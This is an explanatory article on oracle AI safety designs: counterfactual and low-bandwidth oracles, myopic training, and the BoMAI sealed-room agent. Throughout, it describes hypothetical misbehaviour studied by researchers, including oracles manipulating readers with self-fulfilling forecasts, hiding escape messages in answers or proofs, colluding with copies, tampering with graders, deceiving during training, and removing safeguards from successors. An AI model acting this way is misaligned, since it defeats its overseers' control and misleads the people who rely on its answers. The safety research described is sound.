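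But rare erasures make learning slow. An oracle that answers one question a month and has one answer in a hundred erased gets a score about once every eight years. To train an oracle this way, a newspaper would need to ask many more questions or accept more frequent erasures. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes a later variant in which erasures happen only in the model world the system uses for planning, so users never lose a real answer. That variant needs a model accurate enough to predict what would have happened without the answer.

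The reward also has to stop at the end of the episode. Another commenter imagined an oracle that answers every question with a message that would persuade people to release it. Someone would eventually read the message, and the freed oracle could then give itself as much reward as it liked. Armstrong answered that an oracle with an episodic reward gains nothing from this, because its episode ends before anyone reads the message. The commenter asked whether this assumes that the AI will behave well. Armstrong replied that people give the oracle its reward, so they can define the reward as episodic and, if necessary, train the oracle to be episodic. Even so, a trained system may come to pursue something other than that reward.

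### The gap between the forecast and what happens

The counterfactual oracle forecasts a 0.3 chance of a run. The editor prints this, the depositors react, and the chance becomes 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.34. The forecast is the oracle's honest estimate for a month without a forecast, which is no longer the readers' situation.

An error of four points adds only 0.0016 to the expected loss under the Brier rule. However, the editor can't remove the error by printing the corrected figure, because a printed forecast of 0.34 raises the chance of a run to 0.372. If she keeps correcting, she ends up at the fixed point of 0.5, and her newspaper has made the run considerably more likely. But a regulator who reads 0.3 and tells nobody can use the number as it stands, provided that her own decisions don't affect the bank.

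The gap can also be very large. In the stylised pandemic from the previous section, no published forecast could be correct, because policymakers impose social distancing only if they read that many infections are likely. The counterfactual oracle still has a definite answer, because without a forecast there is no distancing and infections are certain to spread. It reports a probability of 1, the policymakers act on it, and there are few infections. This forecast is as wrong as it could be about what happened, but it was a good warning, because the policymakers needed to know what would happen if nobody warned them.

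Armstrong built a small example in which the gap never closes. A simple neural network with one hidden layer predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If the prediction stayed hidden, the company earned its normal profit. If people saw it, the company earned 70% of its normal profit plus 60% of the predicted figure. So if the oracle predicted 6 for a company that would have made 6, publishing the prediction raised its profit to 7.8. Armstrong trained the network only on the hidden predictions. Its error on those fell steadily, while its error on the published ones levelled off well above zero. For the best company, with an expected profit of 23, a perfect counterfactual forecast would be about 7 too low once published.

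The gap is small when the answer barely changes what people do, or when what they do has little effect on the outcome. A weather forecast, for example, doesn't change the weather. But it is hard to know in advance how much an answer will change. *Predicting perverse donors* points out that the intuition that the world with a prediction should resemble the world without it rests on the assumption that the prediction hardly affects behaviour. A powerful oracle is most valuable when its answers are surprising, and people are most likely to act on surprising answers.

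### Cutting the path from answer to reward

A causal influence diagram is a graph of cause and effect that also marks which quantities an agent chooses and which it tries to maximise. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses these diagrams to work out what an agent could gain by controlling. Everitt and colleagues first remove arrows that bring the agent information it has no use for. They then prove that an agent that makes a single decision can have an incentive to control something exactly when a chain of the remaining arrows leads from that thing to the agent's reward. The agent can act on that incentive only if another chain leads from its decision to the same thing.

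In the diagram of an ordinary oracle, one arrow runs from the answer straight to the reward, because the reward depends on what the oracle said. There is also a longer path:

answer → state of the world → reward

The first arrow in this path exists because people read the answer, and the second because the reward depends on whether the answer turns out to be correct. The oracle therefore has a way to influence the world and a reason to do so.

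Everitt and colleagues describe the counterfactual oracle as a machine with two modes, chosen by flipping a biased coin. In "read mode", people see the answer, but the reward is always zero, so nothing can affect it. In "reward mode", nobody sees the answer, so it can't affect the world, but the reward still depends directly on it, which gives the oracle a reason to be accurate. Everitt and colleagues say that whenever the oracle has an incentive to influence the world, it is unable to.

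*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) uses a twin network, a single diagram containing two copies of the world. In one copy people read the oracle's answer, and in the other they don't. The reward depends only on the copy where nobody reads the answer, so the oracle gains nothing by changing the one where people read it.

These diagrams make the argument easy to check, but they can only rule out the influences that someone thought to draw. If an answer could corrupt the machine that grades it, it would have another path to the reward in reward mode. Everitt and colleagues mention a similar problem in existing software, where a player can make the *Super Mario* game environment run arbitrary code by choosing the right sequence of moves.

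### A version without a reward

The oracle doesn't need a reward. Armstrong later recast the design as a sequence predictor, which receives a series of observations and predicts the next one. Sometimes the system hides the prediction from everyone and adds a special symbol, e, to the record. The predictor must always give its best prediction of the next observation assuming that e comes first, even though most predictions are not hidden.

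For the bank, the record might consist of twenty years of monthly reports, with e in the months when an erasure occurred. To make this month's forecast, the predictor adds an e to the end of the record and estimates how likely a run is after it. If h is the record so far and p and p′ are any two predictions, the setup has to satisfy

P(next observation | h, e, p) = P(next observation | h, e, p′)

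Once an erasure has happened, the hidden prediction has no effect on the world, so the predictor doesn't have to search for a fixed point. The counterfactual question is simply "what would have happened if we had not seen this?"

The same predictor can also estimate how much publishing a forecast would affect the world. Armstrong suggests asking it for one prediction that assumes an erasure and another that doesn't, then comparing the two. A large difference suggests that publication could greatly change the outcome. The second prediction is the self-confirming kind, though, so people should be careful how they use it.

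### Random training examples

Wei Dai, in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019), argued that a counterfactual oracle amounts to supervised learning with a few special precautions. In supervised learning, a developer shows a model many inputs together with the correct outputs, called labels, and adjusts the model to bring its answers closer to the labels. Armstrong's "erasure" is the decision to use a question for training.

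One precaution is to keep the model's answer from influencing the label. People may look at the question to produce the label, but the answer must stay hidden until a program compares it with the label.

Training on a fixed archive also meets this condition, without the need to hide live answers, but archives go out of date. A model trained on bank runs from when customers queued at the counter may do badly when they can move their savings by phone. Dai's version therefore keeps learning during use, which is called online learning, and takes its training examples from the questions people are currently asking.

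The random choice comes after the model has answered. To explain why this matters, Dai quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who had proposed a similar scheme called "counterfactual oversight". If the model cannot predict which questions will be used for training, those questions cannot differ noticeably from the rest, so a model that behaves well on them must also behave well on the others. A developer who picked the training questions in advance would not have this assurance, because the model might learn to recognize them.

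This is reassuring about typical behaviour but much less so about rare disasters. With one erasure in a hundred, any particular answer has a 99% chance of reaching its readers without being scored. If a single answer could do irreparable harm, that harm may happen before training can correct the behaviour.

### Choosing from a short list

Armstrong's other design, which he calls the on-policy oracle or, in later versions, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read the answer that earns the reward. He tries to make this safe by tightly limiting what the oracle can say. Its users write a list of permitted answers, and the oracle has to choose one.

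To show why this might help, Armstrong models manipulation as smuggling a secret. Alice asks the questions, and an eavesdropper, Eve, sees every answer. The oracle gets the maximum reward if Eve learns a certain key, which stands for an argument that would convince Alice to let the oracle out. If an answer is too short to contain the whole key, the oracle can't pass it on, so it may as well answer the question.

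A choice among 1,000 options carries about 10 bits of information, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, so the short list leaves no room for a long persuasive message. But nobody knows how long the key is. Armstrong says it could be very short if the box has a flaw the oracle can exploit, or extremely long if the oracle has to win over a large group of sceptical outsiders who each have a veto.

An investor might give the oracle a list of 1,000 companies and ask which one's shares will do best over the year. At the end of the year, she ranks the companies and gives the oracle a reward between 1, for choosing the best, and 0, for choosing the worst. She doesn't need to define success mathematically. If the oracle can predict how she will judge the results, it can answer questions even when she can only recognise a good answer by seeing it. With a counterfactual oracle, a machine has to be able to work out the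 score while the oracle's answer stays hidden.

The low-bandwidth oracle can still make its answers come true. Armstrong therefore recommends questions whose best answer stays the same after people hear it. For example, a company that everyone already expects to do well may remain the top choice after the investor buys its shares. The worst questions are those where naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely, because the oracle would then be choosing the outcome instead of predicting it.

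Splitting a question between several oracles can also defeat the limit. Suppose Alice faces a hundred doors, with a prize behind one and traps behind the others, and the secret key is six bits long. A single oracle that could name any door could encode the whole key in its answer. So Alice asks one oracle for the first digit of the door's number and another for the second. Each oracle can choose among only ten digits, enough to convey three bits but not six. But Alice can't check either digit until she has both, and by then each oracle may have passed on half of the key.

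Armstrong's solution is to ask questions whose answers people can check one step at a time. For example, Alice might face ten doors, with ten more behind each and a sign behind the correct first door. She can ask about the first choice, walk through, see the sign and reward the oracle before she asks about the second. The first oracle's episode is over by then, so it gains nothing by starting a message for another oracle to finish.

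Armstrong later compared his designs in a simulation where the oracle predicted a number between −5 and 5, and the outcome depended partly on the published prediction. He placed a tiny region near 2.5 where every prediction scored perfectly, to represent an answer that hacks the system or tricks its users. An oracle that could choose any of 101 values, in steps of 0.1, found this region and gave no other answer afterward. An oracle restricted to the 11 whole numbers missed it and settled on −2 or −3. A counterfactual oracle learned only from the one turn in ten when the program replaced its output with a zero, so the trick could not improve its score. It settled on 1, the correct average for those turns.

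However, the restricted oracle's list excluded the trick only by luck, since a trick at 3 would have been on it. A shorter list is less likely to include a dangerous answer, but the people who write it still have to make sure it doesn't.

### Which questions are worth asking?

Both designs limit what people can ask, so Armstrong's 2019 announcement, *Contest*, offered $1,000 for safe and useful questions. Entrants had to say how long an episode would last and how the oracle would get its score by the end of it. This rules out many of the things people might most want to know, such as whether a policy will prove wise in a hundred years.

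Armstrong's example was choosing among a million AI safety projects. A low-bandwidth oracle could name one team. The funders would support that team and another chosen at random, then reward the oracle if they judged after a year that its choice had done better. With a counterfactual oracle, the funders would promise to pick two teams at random after an erasure, support both for a year and compare them. The oracle would name the team it predicted would beat the others most consistently.

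In some entries, the counterfactual oracle would make ordinary forecasts, such as the answers to open questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, or how members of a citizens' assembly would vote on a new law after months of discussion. In another, it would supply proofs of famous mathematical conjectures, which a program could check. In others, it would predict work that people had not yet done. Wei Dai suggested asking for the posts that would receive the most votes over some future period on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI alignment research. Another entrant proposed that, after an erasure, people wait a week and then write the most useful message they could to their past selves. The oracle would try to predict that message.

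Most of the better ideas for the low-bandwidth oracle involved having it point to something that people could then examine. It might choose the location and type of the most serious bug in a program, or the neighbourhoods to evacuate before the next natural disaster. One entrant proposed giving it a plan for building a safe AI and a list of possible criticisms, then asking which was most worth pursuing. Researchers would spend equal time on that criticism and on one chosen at random, and reward the oracle if its choice proved more useful.

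A few entrants thought that a machine-checked proof would be safe to read because the checker had confirmed it. Armstrong replied that an oracle could easily hide a message in a correct proof by adding unnecessary lemmas and steps. A checker confirms that the answer is right but doesn't limit what else it may contain, and a low-bandwidth oracle's safety depends entirely on that limit.

In *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (2020), Armstrong gave Dai the prize for the counterfactual oracle. He found that the best suggestions used the oracle to speed up difficult human work, by asking what people would have achieved if they had done it themselves. This suits the design, but the researchers must be ready to do the work after an erasure. If they wouldn't spend a year on the problem, the oracle will predict what they would actually have written, which may be nothing. If one answer in a hundred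 is erased, they do the work that one time and get a prediction of it the other 99 times.

Dai also shared the prize for the low-bandwidth oracle with the person who proposed the idea about criticising plans. His winning question asked where the police should look for evidence of the most serious crime that someone was committing or planning. The oracle would choose a place from a short list, officers would search it, and the reward would depend on how serious a crime they found. Dai said this could support a "minimally intrusive police state". The short list may keep the oracle from manipulating the police, but it doesn't limit how they use the answers.

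## What counterexamples have been raised against counterfactual oracles?

Armstrong and O'Rourke described the counterfactual oracle as safe and useful. Wei Dai thought this claim seemed wrong or misleading, and listed several unsolved problems in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. The case for the design holds for a single oracle that cares only about its reward and earns it only when nobody has read any answer to the question. The counterexamples describe ways one of these conditions can fail.

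### Asking again after an erasure

Suppose the editor's oracle again has a one-in-a-hundred chance of erasure. The probability of a bank run is 0.3 if the newspaper prints nothing and 0.1 + 0.8p if it prints a forecast of p. If the editor never asks twice, the oracle forecasts 0.3.

Suppose she is willing to ask once more after an erasure. The oracle's second forecast will be 0.3, because it is scored only if it is also erased, and then she gives up. But she will almost certainly print that 0.3, which raises the chance of a run to 34%, so the first forecast has to be 0.34. If she is willing to ask up to ten more times, the first forecast is 0.48. If she keeps asking until she gets an answer, some forecast always reaches the depositors, so the oracle reports the fixed point of 0.5.

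The oracle is honest throughout, but the repeated questions have undone the effect of the erasures.

Armstrong's rule prevents this if the editor obeys it and waits until the question has resolved. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes expect that operators will want every answer and will reword a question to ask it again. For example, the editor might ask how much cash the bank will need next week. The answer would reveal most of what the erasure was supposed to hide, and the oracle would again learn from a month in which its predictions had an effect. A newspaper can easily ban repeated questions, but banning all related questions would rule out much of what it wants to know.

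Readers may also react to the erasure itself. Suppose depositors expect a forecast every month and take a blank space as a sign of suppressed bad news, which raises the chance of a run to 60%. The oracle then honestly forecasts 0.6 every month. When the newspaper prints this, the chance of a run is 58%, so the forecast looks accurate. Without the panic over blank spaces, the oracle would have forecast 0.3 and the chance would have been 34%. The panic therefore makes a run more likely in the 99 months out of a hundred when the forecast is printed, even though a blank space appears in only one.

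The newspaper could fill the space with a number from a much simpler source, an idea that Rubi and Johannes also consider. If it prints the historical average of 0.3 after each erasure, and depositors treat this like any other forecast, the chance of a run in those months is 34%. The oracle therefore forecasts 0.34, and printing that forecast raises the chance to about 37%. This is a good fix for the bank because the substitute gives the oracle a definite and fairly normal world to predict. Someone other than the oracle must still choose the substitute.

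A more radical option is to ask what would happen if the oracle didn't exist. But people in that world would still want an answer, so they might build another oracle. The first oracle would then have to predict the second one's answer, and the second would face the same problem. Asking about a world where nobody can build any oracle stops this regress, but that world may be too different from ours to be informative. A commenter suggested a world where oracles exist but, as if by a law of nature, nobody can read their predictions, so people have no reason to build a second one. This world seems closer to ours, but developers can't train an oracle on this scenario by hiding answers at random, because hiding one answer doesn't make all the others unreadable.

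### Two oracles and one bank

A rival newspaper can cause the same problem as an impatient editor. Suppose the rival has its own counterfactual oracle and random device, and asks about the same bank. When an erasure hides the first oracle's forecast, the second oracle's forecast still appears in print 99% of the time, so each oracle has to predict how depositors will react to the other's forecast. If both reason this way and depositors react to whatever forecast they see, both report 0.49.

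Removing one oracle's answer changes very little when another oracle supplies a similar one. Rubi and Johannes give the example of two AI companies whose oracles predict semiconductor prices. Each oracle adjusts its forecast to the other's, so they can settle only on a fixed point, where neither forecast changes in response to the other. This can happen even if the oracles neither conspire nor aim for a predictable world.

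If both newspapers used the same random device, their forecasts would disappear together and both oracles would report 0.3. This works for two newspapers that trust each other. But fully protecting an oracle would require sharing the device with every other oracle whose answers could affect the outcome, including those of competitors and foreign governments.

The problem gets worse if the oracles are identical and each can infer that the other will give the same forecast. Neither can influence the other's answer, but each can treat its own answer as evidence of the other's. If both report 0.49, each expects a Brier loss of about 0.25 after an erasure. If both report 0, the printed forecast calms depositors and the expected loss falls to about 0.10. By reporting 0, the oracles manipulate the readers, even though each is rewarded only for an answer that nobody reads.

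In this case the manipulation happens to save the bank, but both oracles would announce a run instead if that made the outcome more predictable.

An oracle that ignores such evidence can take the other's forecast of 0 as given and lower its own loss to about 0.09 by reporting 0.10. The other then has a reason to adjust too, and the pair drifts back to 0.49. Decision theorists call this reasoning causal because it considers only the effects of a choice. Reasoning that also considers what a choice reveals about similar agents is often called acausal.

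A commenter on *Oracle paper* described a more alarming version, in which certain answers would persuade people to free an oracle, which would then free all the others. An oracle that gives such an answer has evidence that earlier oracles did too, because they reasoned the same way. It may conclude that one of them is already free and about to release it. Ending its episode before anyone reads its answer doesn't prevent this, because the oracle is relying on an earlier answer that people have already read.

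### An oracle that refuses to make deals

Armstrong took this problem seriously and worked out how two oracles might trade. Suppose each can give either an honest answer or a manipulative one that contains a disguised design for a dangerous AI. If people read the design and build the AI, it will arrange events so that the other oracle's hidden answer gets the highest possible score, as long as that answer was manipulative too. Long answers would have room for such a design, perhaps in digits that nobody cares about.

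If each oracle's answer has a 1% chance of being erased, both answers stay hidden in 1 case out of 10,000, while one particular oracle's answer stays hidden and people read the other's in 99. The manipulative answer may lose points in the first situation but gains them in the second, which is 99 times as common. It therefore raises the expected score as long as the gain is more than 1/99 of the loss.

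Building one's own oracle to reason causally doesn't prevent manipulation if the other oracle, built by someone less careful, commits itself to manipulating. The causal oracle can work out that people will probably read the other oracle's answer and build the AI, which will then reward a manipulative answer. It takes this as a fact about the world and gives the manipulative answer too.

Armstrong's proposed oracle reasons in two steps. It first assumes that it and any copies of it will give a fixed default answer, such as a blank page, and works out what everyone else will do in that case. A rival gains nothing by helping an oracle that only returns blank pages, so the rival answers honestly. The oracle then takes the rival's honesty as given and chooses its own best answer, which is also honest.

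This breaks the trade, but it makes the oracle's model of the world slightly inaccurate. Suppose the two newspapers use copies of this oracle with a default forecast of 0.3. Each copy assumes that the other will print 0.3, so it reports 0.34. But the other also reports 0.34, so the chance of a run after one erasure is about 37%. An error of three percentage points seems acceptable if it keeps the oracle from colluding, though the error could be larger when each oracle's best answer depends strongly on the other's.

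The remedy has other weaknesses. A rival could pretend that it will manipulate regardless of what happens, or someone could build it to really do so for the same purpose, and the oracle would have to recognise both. The oracle also has to know which oracle it is, because even a causal reasoner that can't tell itself from its copies has reason to choose the policy that is best for all of them.

Armstrong also warns that an agent with this decision procedure would try to design a successor without it, because the procedure makes the agent miss out on useful forms of cooperation. Developers would have to prevent training or self-modification from removing the procedure. Armstrong has described an oracle that would refuse the trade, but developers don't know how to train a neural network to reason this way and keep doing so.

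### When the honest answer comes from a dangerous AI

In some entries to Armstrong's contest, people would ask the oracle to predict what they would write after an erasure, such as a message to their past selves. For example, a research team might ask for the message it would write after another month of work.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a dangerous AI takes control of the team's computers during that month and writes the message itself. An oracle that picks one possible message at random, weighted by probability, will then give the team the AI's text one time in a hundred. The oracle has been honest and has predicted correctly, but the text may contain instructions for building that AI.

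The AI needs a reason to write such a message. It exists in a world where the erasure happened and it has already taken over, so helping an AI in another possible world brings it no direct benefit. Dai pointed out that it would have to be willing to give something up in its own world for a gain in a world that, from its perspective, never came about. An AI would do this under some decision theories but not others, so the 1% is an upper limit for this one question.

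Numerical forecasts are open to a similar attack. An AI that controls the outcome can make an oracle's hidden forecast come true. It would do this only for forecasts containing a message that leads people to build it sooner, which gives the oracle a reason to include such a message. The attacker need not be an AI. Dai's post on counterfactual oracles also lists an unfriendly government taking control of the reward among the remaining problems.

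Repeated use can extend the danger much further into the future. Suppose the team asks in January for a message from February, in February for one from March, and so on to the end of the year. If a dangerous AI would arise in December, its message could reach the team in November and lead people to build it then. That AI could then write the message the team reads in October, and so on back to January. If each month carries a 1% risk, the risk to the January question is about 11% for a chain of twelve months and about 70% for a chain of ten years. These figures assume that every such AI sends a message and every message works. If no dangerous AI would otherwise arise, a chain of this kind can't create one, although two oracles trading with each other might.

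The team can break the chain by not using its oracles for a month after every erasure. January's oracle then predicts a February in which nobody receives a message from March. Since erasures are rare, the team would lose little by doing this, and it could insure itself against the loss. But other people must stop using their oracles too, and the original 1% risk remains.

Asking about shorter periods reduces that risk. If the oracle predicts only the next ten minutes, an AI would have to arise, take over and reward the oracle within that time. Armstrong also suggested cancelling the oracle's reward and shutting it down if a takeover seemed imminent. This reduces the incentive to help an attacker, but it doesn't protect a team that asked for a future text and got one written by an AI.

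Another defence is to read a statistic instead of a message. The team could agree to write only whether a line of research had succeeded, then ask the oracle whether the chance of a "yes" is above 20%. An AI with a 1% chance of writing the reply can shift this probability by at most one percentage point, so it can change the oracle's answer only when the true probability is already close to 20%. This is a strong protection, but it rules out long texts, which Dai noted many of his proposals were designed to produce.

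Evan Hubinger and colleagues examined the general problem in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which treats large language models as predictors of the world. Such a model may predict the output of another AI without its users realising, which they regard as potentially fatal. Their main remedy is to describe the situation in the question so that the most likely author of the answer is a human.

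This becomes harder as people ask for more impressive text. Suppose humans would publish a complete solution to a hard problem in one future out of 1,000, while a dangerous AI would arise in one out of 100 and always publish something that looks like a solution. Out of 100,000 futures, 1,000 contain the AI's text and 99 contain a human solution. A user who asks for the text of the solution, on the assumption that one exists, will get the AI's version about 91% of the time.

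The user could ask about a world without advanced AI. Rubi and Johannes note that such a world might still produce useful research on AI alignment, but wouldn't produce good policies for delaying the development of advanced AI. Also, nobody could check the oracle's description of that world, so training might favour a description that is easy to predict over one that is accurate.

### Several systems fit the same training data

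Even if the reward gives the right incentive, training may produce a system that pursues something else. Rubi and Johannes consider an oracle trained on historical records. Its forecasts had no effect on the events in those records, so the records can't show how it will behave once people read its answers. Many systems could give identical answers on the old data and then behave differently once their answers are read.

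For the nervous depositors, some of these systems would behave as follows.

| What the system has learned to do | What it forecasts once people read its answers |
|---|---|
| Estimate the chance of a run in a month without a forecast | 0.3 |
| Find a forecast that stays correct after publication | 0.5 |
| Find the forecast with the best expected score after publication | 0 or 1 |
| Do well on all the questions it will ever receive | Whatever leads the editor to ask easier questions |
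| Make its earlier forecasts come true | Whatever helps an earlier forecast |
| Cooperate with its copies | Whatever works best if all the copies answer alike |

Training with erasures rules out more of these systems than training on an archive. After an erasure, a forecast of 0.3 has a lower expected loss than 0, 0.5 or 1, so training penalises systems that always assume publication. The last three systems are harder to exclude because they might forecast 0.3 in ordinary months and depart from it only when they detect a large enough advantage. Random selection would catch frequent distortions, but probably not a single one at a critical moment.

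Rubi and Johannes call an oracle "consequence-blind" if it ignores every connection between its prediction and the world. It must ignore the causal effects of its answer, such as depositors withdrawing their money, and what its answer implies about the answers of its copies. This is stricter than requiring it to predict a world where its answer stays hidden. They compare a counterfactual oracle with someone who is asked whether Harry Potter or Superman would win a fight. The question is about a fictional world, but the person may still choose an answer to impress friends in the real one.

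A system that didn't know it could affect the world would have no reason to try, but removing this knowledge from a capable model would be difficult. Developers would have to find and delete every part of the model that represents it, or censor the training data so thoroughly that the model couldn't infer it. The model might be able to infer it from a fact as basic as "machines can make predictions".

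Training may favour a system that simply reports its estimate over one that makes the same estimate and then searches for a better-scoring report, because the search takes extra work and brings no benefit when forecasts have no influence. Rubi and Johannes also hope that training will produce causal reasoners by default. However, a clever acausal reasoner could give the same answers on the training data, and they conclude that an oracle that ignores both kinds of effect is unlikely to arise by default. They know of no training process that would make it more likely.

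The alignment researcher Alex Turner raised a related objection that the machine grading the answers is a physical device, which an oracle might find a way to tamper with. Dai initially thought it would be enough to train a system that tries to reduce the real difference between its forecast and the outcome, instead of the number the device displays. The two aims lead to the same behaviour as long as tampering is impossible. But Dai then noticed that a system trying to reduce the real difference could still do so by escaping and changing the outcome. Developers would need a system that tries to be accurate while acting as if it could not influence what it predicts. Dai called this a rather unnatural kind of agent for training to produce.

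### Does the idea work outside a box?

Michaël Trazzi distinguished two doubts about the design: whether it avoids all manipulation, and whether adding the same feature to a different kind of AI would make that AI safer.

On the first point, a critic argued that the design moves the difficulty to the box and the automatic grader, which must both withstand a superintelligence while nobody may see the answer. Dai replied that storing a forecast and later measuring its distance from the outcome requires only a very simple program. Such a program is surely harder to fool than a human reader, but it would not be enough if the computer running it were insecure.

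Another worry was that an untrained oracle might produce a dangerous message by chance while trying out answers, since people read 99 of every 100. Random text is extremely unlikely to persuade anyone of anything, and developers can train the oracle on old data before they use it. They should also leave the unhidden answers out of training. If they instead include these answers with their automatic score of zero, good and bad forecasts get the same score 99 times out of 100, and the oracle may learn slowly or learn the wrong thing.

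Trazzi's other doubt is harder to answer. Dai's precaution of keeping a system's output from influencing its training labels works for any model that learns to match recorded examples. But a forecast is unusual because it can be graded even if nobody reads it, since the bank still survives or fails. If an AI instead manages the bank's reserves and a random device blocks one of its transfers, that transfer has no result to grade.

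## What does it mean for an AI to care only about its current answer?

Some tasks produce a result to grade only if the output is used, such as writing an argument for someone to read or making a transfer. For these tasks, some researchers have proposed leaving the output visible and making the system myopic instead. A myopic system may greatly affect the distant future, but it gives those effects no weight when it chooses what to do.

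Myopia is attractive mainly because it might prevent slow deception. A system that behaves well through a year of tests so that it can do as it likes afterwards gives something up now for a larger gain later, which a truly myopic system would never do. But "myopic" can describe a system's reward, training or reasoning, and a system can be myopic in one of these respects but not in the others.

### Reward, training and reasoning

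One toy problem gives an agent a single button. Pressing it earns a reward of 1 in the current episode and costs 10 in the next. If the agent multiplies next episode's reward by a discount factor γ, pressing is worth

1 − 10γ

With γ = 1, the agent would lose 9 by pressing, so it leaves the button alone. With γ = 0, it presses. An agent with γ = 0 has a myopic objective. In an episode of m steps, numbered from 0, such an agent at step j maximises the expected value of

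r(j) + r(j+1) + … + r(m−1)

and no reward from a later episode appears in the sum.

Researchers want the agent to press the button because refraining, like deception, means accepting less reward now to get more later. A small γ isn't a safe substitute for zero, because an agent with γ = 0.05 presses this button but would leave it alone if the later cost were 100.

Whether training is myopic depends on how the learning method assigns credit. Abram Demski's *Partial Agency* (2019) explains why supervised learning tends to be myopic in this sense. Suppose a model answers two questions in a row, and its first answer affects how hard the second question is. If it answers the first honestly, its expected loss is 0.21 on that question and 0.25 on the second. Slanting the first answer changes these losses to 0.25 and 0.09, which lowers the total from 0.46 to 0.34.

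Supervised learning still discourages slanting the first answer to make the second question easier. When the training program adjusts the model for the first question, slanting scores 0.04 worse. When it adjusts the model for the second, it strengthens whichever parts of the network gave the easy answer, and these may not be the parts that made the question easy. Demski compares the parts that gave the easy answer to parasites, because they benefit from the slanting without being penalized for it. The parts that do the slanting keep being penalized and gradually lose influence.

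In symbols, the loss L on the second question depends on the model's answer a and on the question q, and both depend on the network's weights w. The full slope is

(∂L/∂a)(da/dw) + (∂L/∂q)(dq/dw)

and supervised learning uses only the first term. It treats the question as given, which makes it a kind of stop-gradient. Reinforcement learning does keep track of which earlier actions led to a later reward, so it can teach a model to slant the first answer.

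A commenter suggested that supervised learning has this property because it treats its examples as independent. Demski replied that an ideal Bayesian predictor behaves the same way without assuming independence. A hypothesis that makes bad forecasts to simplify the world loses weight for them. A rival that predicts the simplified world without having made those forecasts gains weight at its expense, until the first hypothesis has too little weight to change what the predictor reports. Demski admits an exception when the same parts of a network happen to both change the question and exploit the change. Training would then reinforce both behaviors, but he considers this arrangement fragile.

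Myopic reasoning is a property of the finished model. Training can produce an inner optimiser, a model that itself pursues a goal, possibly different from its training objective. An inner optimiser reasons myopically if it chooses the answer with the highest expected value of u(now), rather than of u(now) + u(later). Demski warns that an inner optimiser could give short-sighted answers throughout training while having longer-term values. A model with the goal of being deployed might press the button a thousand times only because it had inferred that training rewards pressing. Hubinger added in a comment that far-sighted reasoning may be simpler for training to find, because optimising through some channels while ignoring others is mathematically strange.

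Even a model that reasons myopically can choose not to press the button. Suppose pressing it reduces the reward of every agent beyond episode 1,000 by 10, and the agent can't tell which episode it is in. If it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is already past episode 1,000, its immediate reward gives it a reason not to press. It could also decide not to press by reasoning about what its choice reveals about its copies.

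### When the outcome arrives before the episode ends

Suppose the newspaper's oracle has a perfectly myopic objective. It makes one forecast of a bank run in an episode that lasts until the end of the month, and it cares about nothing after that. Depositors still react to the printed forecast within the month, so announcing that a run is certain scores better than the honest forecast of 0.5. Myopia doesn't prevent this manipulation, because all of it happens within the episode.

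Myopia removes the incentive to manipulate readers in order to score better on other questions. Rubi and Johannes point out that an oracle minimising its total loss over its lifetime does best if people stop asking it questions. An oracle maximising its total accuracy would prefer a rapid stream of easy questions. A myopic oracle has no preference about what people ask next.

Rubi and Johannes are also fairly hopeful about the manipulation that remains. If readers learn from a forecast that their own actions will end badly for them, they will usually do something else, so forecasts that stay true after publication should mostly describe outcomes their readers like. They allow for exceptions where each person gains by acting on bad news, as when investors sell because they expect the market to fall. Unfortunately, a bank run is one of these exceptions.

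Ending the episode sooner, say an hour after the forecast, would keep the depositors' reaction from affecting the score. But the outcome would also come too late to count, so someone would have to grade the forecast by how convincing it looked.

Redwood Research's *Recursive forecasting* (2026) proposes a way to get long-range forecasts from a model that cares only about results people can check soon after it answers. In January, the developers ask the model what it will forecast in February about the bank's position at the end of the year. In February, they grade the January answer against the new forecast and ask what the model will say in March. They grade the last forecast in the chain against what actually happens. Each episode is short, but every forecast is still tied, at least indirectly, to the real outcome. The method is meant for a model that doesn't try hard on questions that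 take a long time to resolve, and it doesn't prevent manipulation. If the newspaper prints an alarming forecast in January, nervous depositors may weaken the bank and push the February forecast in the same direction, so the model can still gain by steering events one month at a time.

### An agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a design called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), which avoids this problem by finishing the grading before anything can affect the outside world.

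BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with one door, and a human operator sits in the room with it. At each step, BoMAI prints a limited amount of text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and gives it a reward between 0 and 1. No information can leave while the door is closed. When the operator presses the button to open the door, the computer ends the episode by filling in a reward of 0 for every remaining step, and then the door opens. The next episode starts when an operator returns and the door has locked again. Each episode also has a time limit.

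A powerful enough ordinary reinforcement learner would have a reason to take control of whatever supplies its reward and to keep people from interfering. BoMAI could influence the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving. By then its rewards for the episode are final, so seizing power outside would earn it nothing, even if it knew exactly how to do it. A counterfactual oracle gets a similar result by hiding its answer, but BoMAI's operator can read and judge the answer, which allows tasks that no program can grade, such as proposing a research agenda.

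The room does limit what people can reward. If the editor went in and asked for a forecast of a bank run, she would have to grade it before coming out, without knowing whether the bank had survived.

BoMAI learns by using Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of a huge collection of world-models. Each world-model is a program that predicts, from the text BoMAI prints, what the operator will type and what reward will follow. At the start of each episode, BoMAI takes the most probable program and picks the actions that program predicts will earn the most reward before the episode ends.

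In some episodes, a human mentor chooses the actions instead. The probability of handing an episode to the mentor is proportional to how much BoMAI expects to learn from it. BoMAI starts with finite uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and this probability falls towards zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would. The proof assumes that the collection includes the true description of the world and the mentor's true way of choosing actions. That assumption makes the algorithm impractical, because it would have to simulate the entire world and many rival versions of it.

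### Why the room is not enough

BoMAI could still be wrong about where its reward comes from. In one world-model, the reward might be the number the operator enters, and in another, the number stored in a certain memory cell of the computer. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the two models give the same reward for every past episode. But under the memory model, BoMAI has a reason to trick the operator into starting a process in the outside world that later overwrites the cell. Cohen and colleagues take this as a warning that a causal diagram can look reassuring even when the system's behaviour isn't safe.

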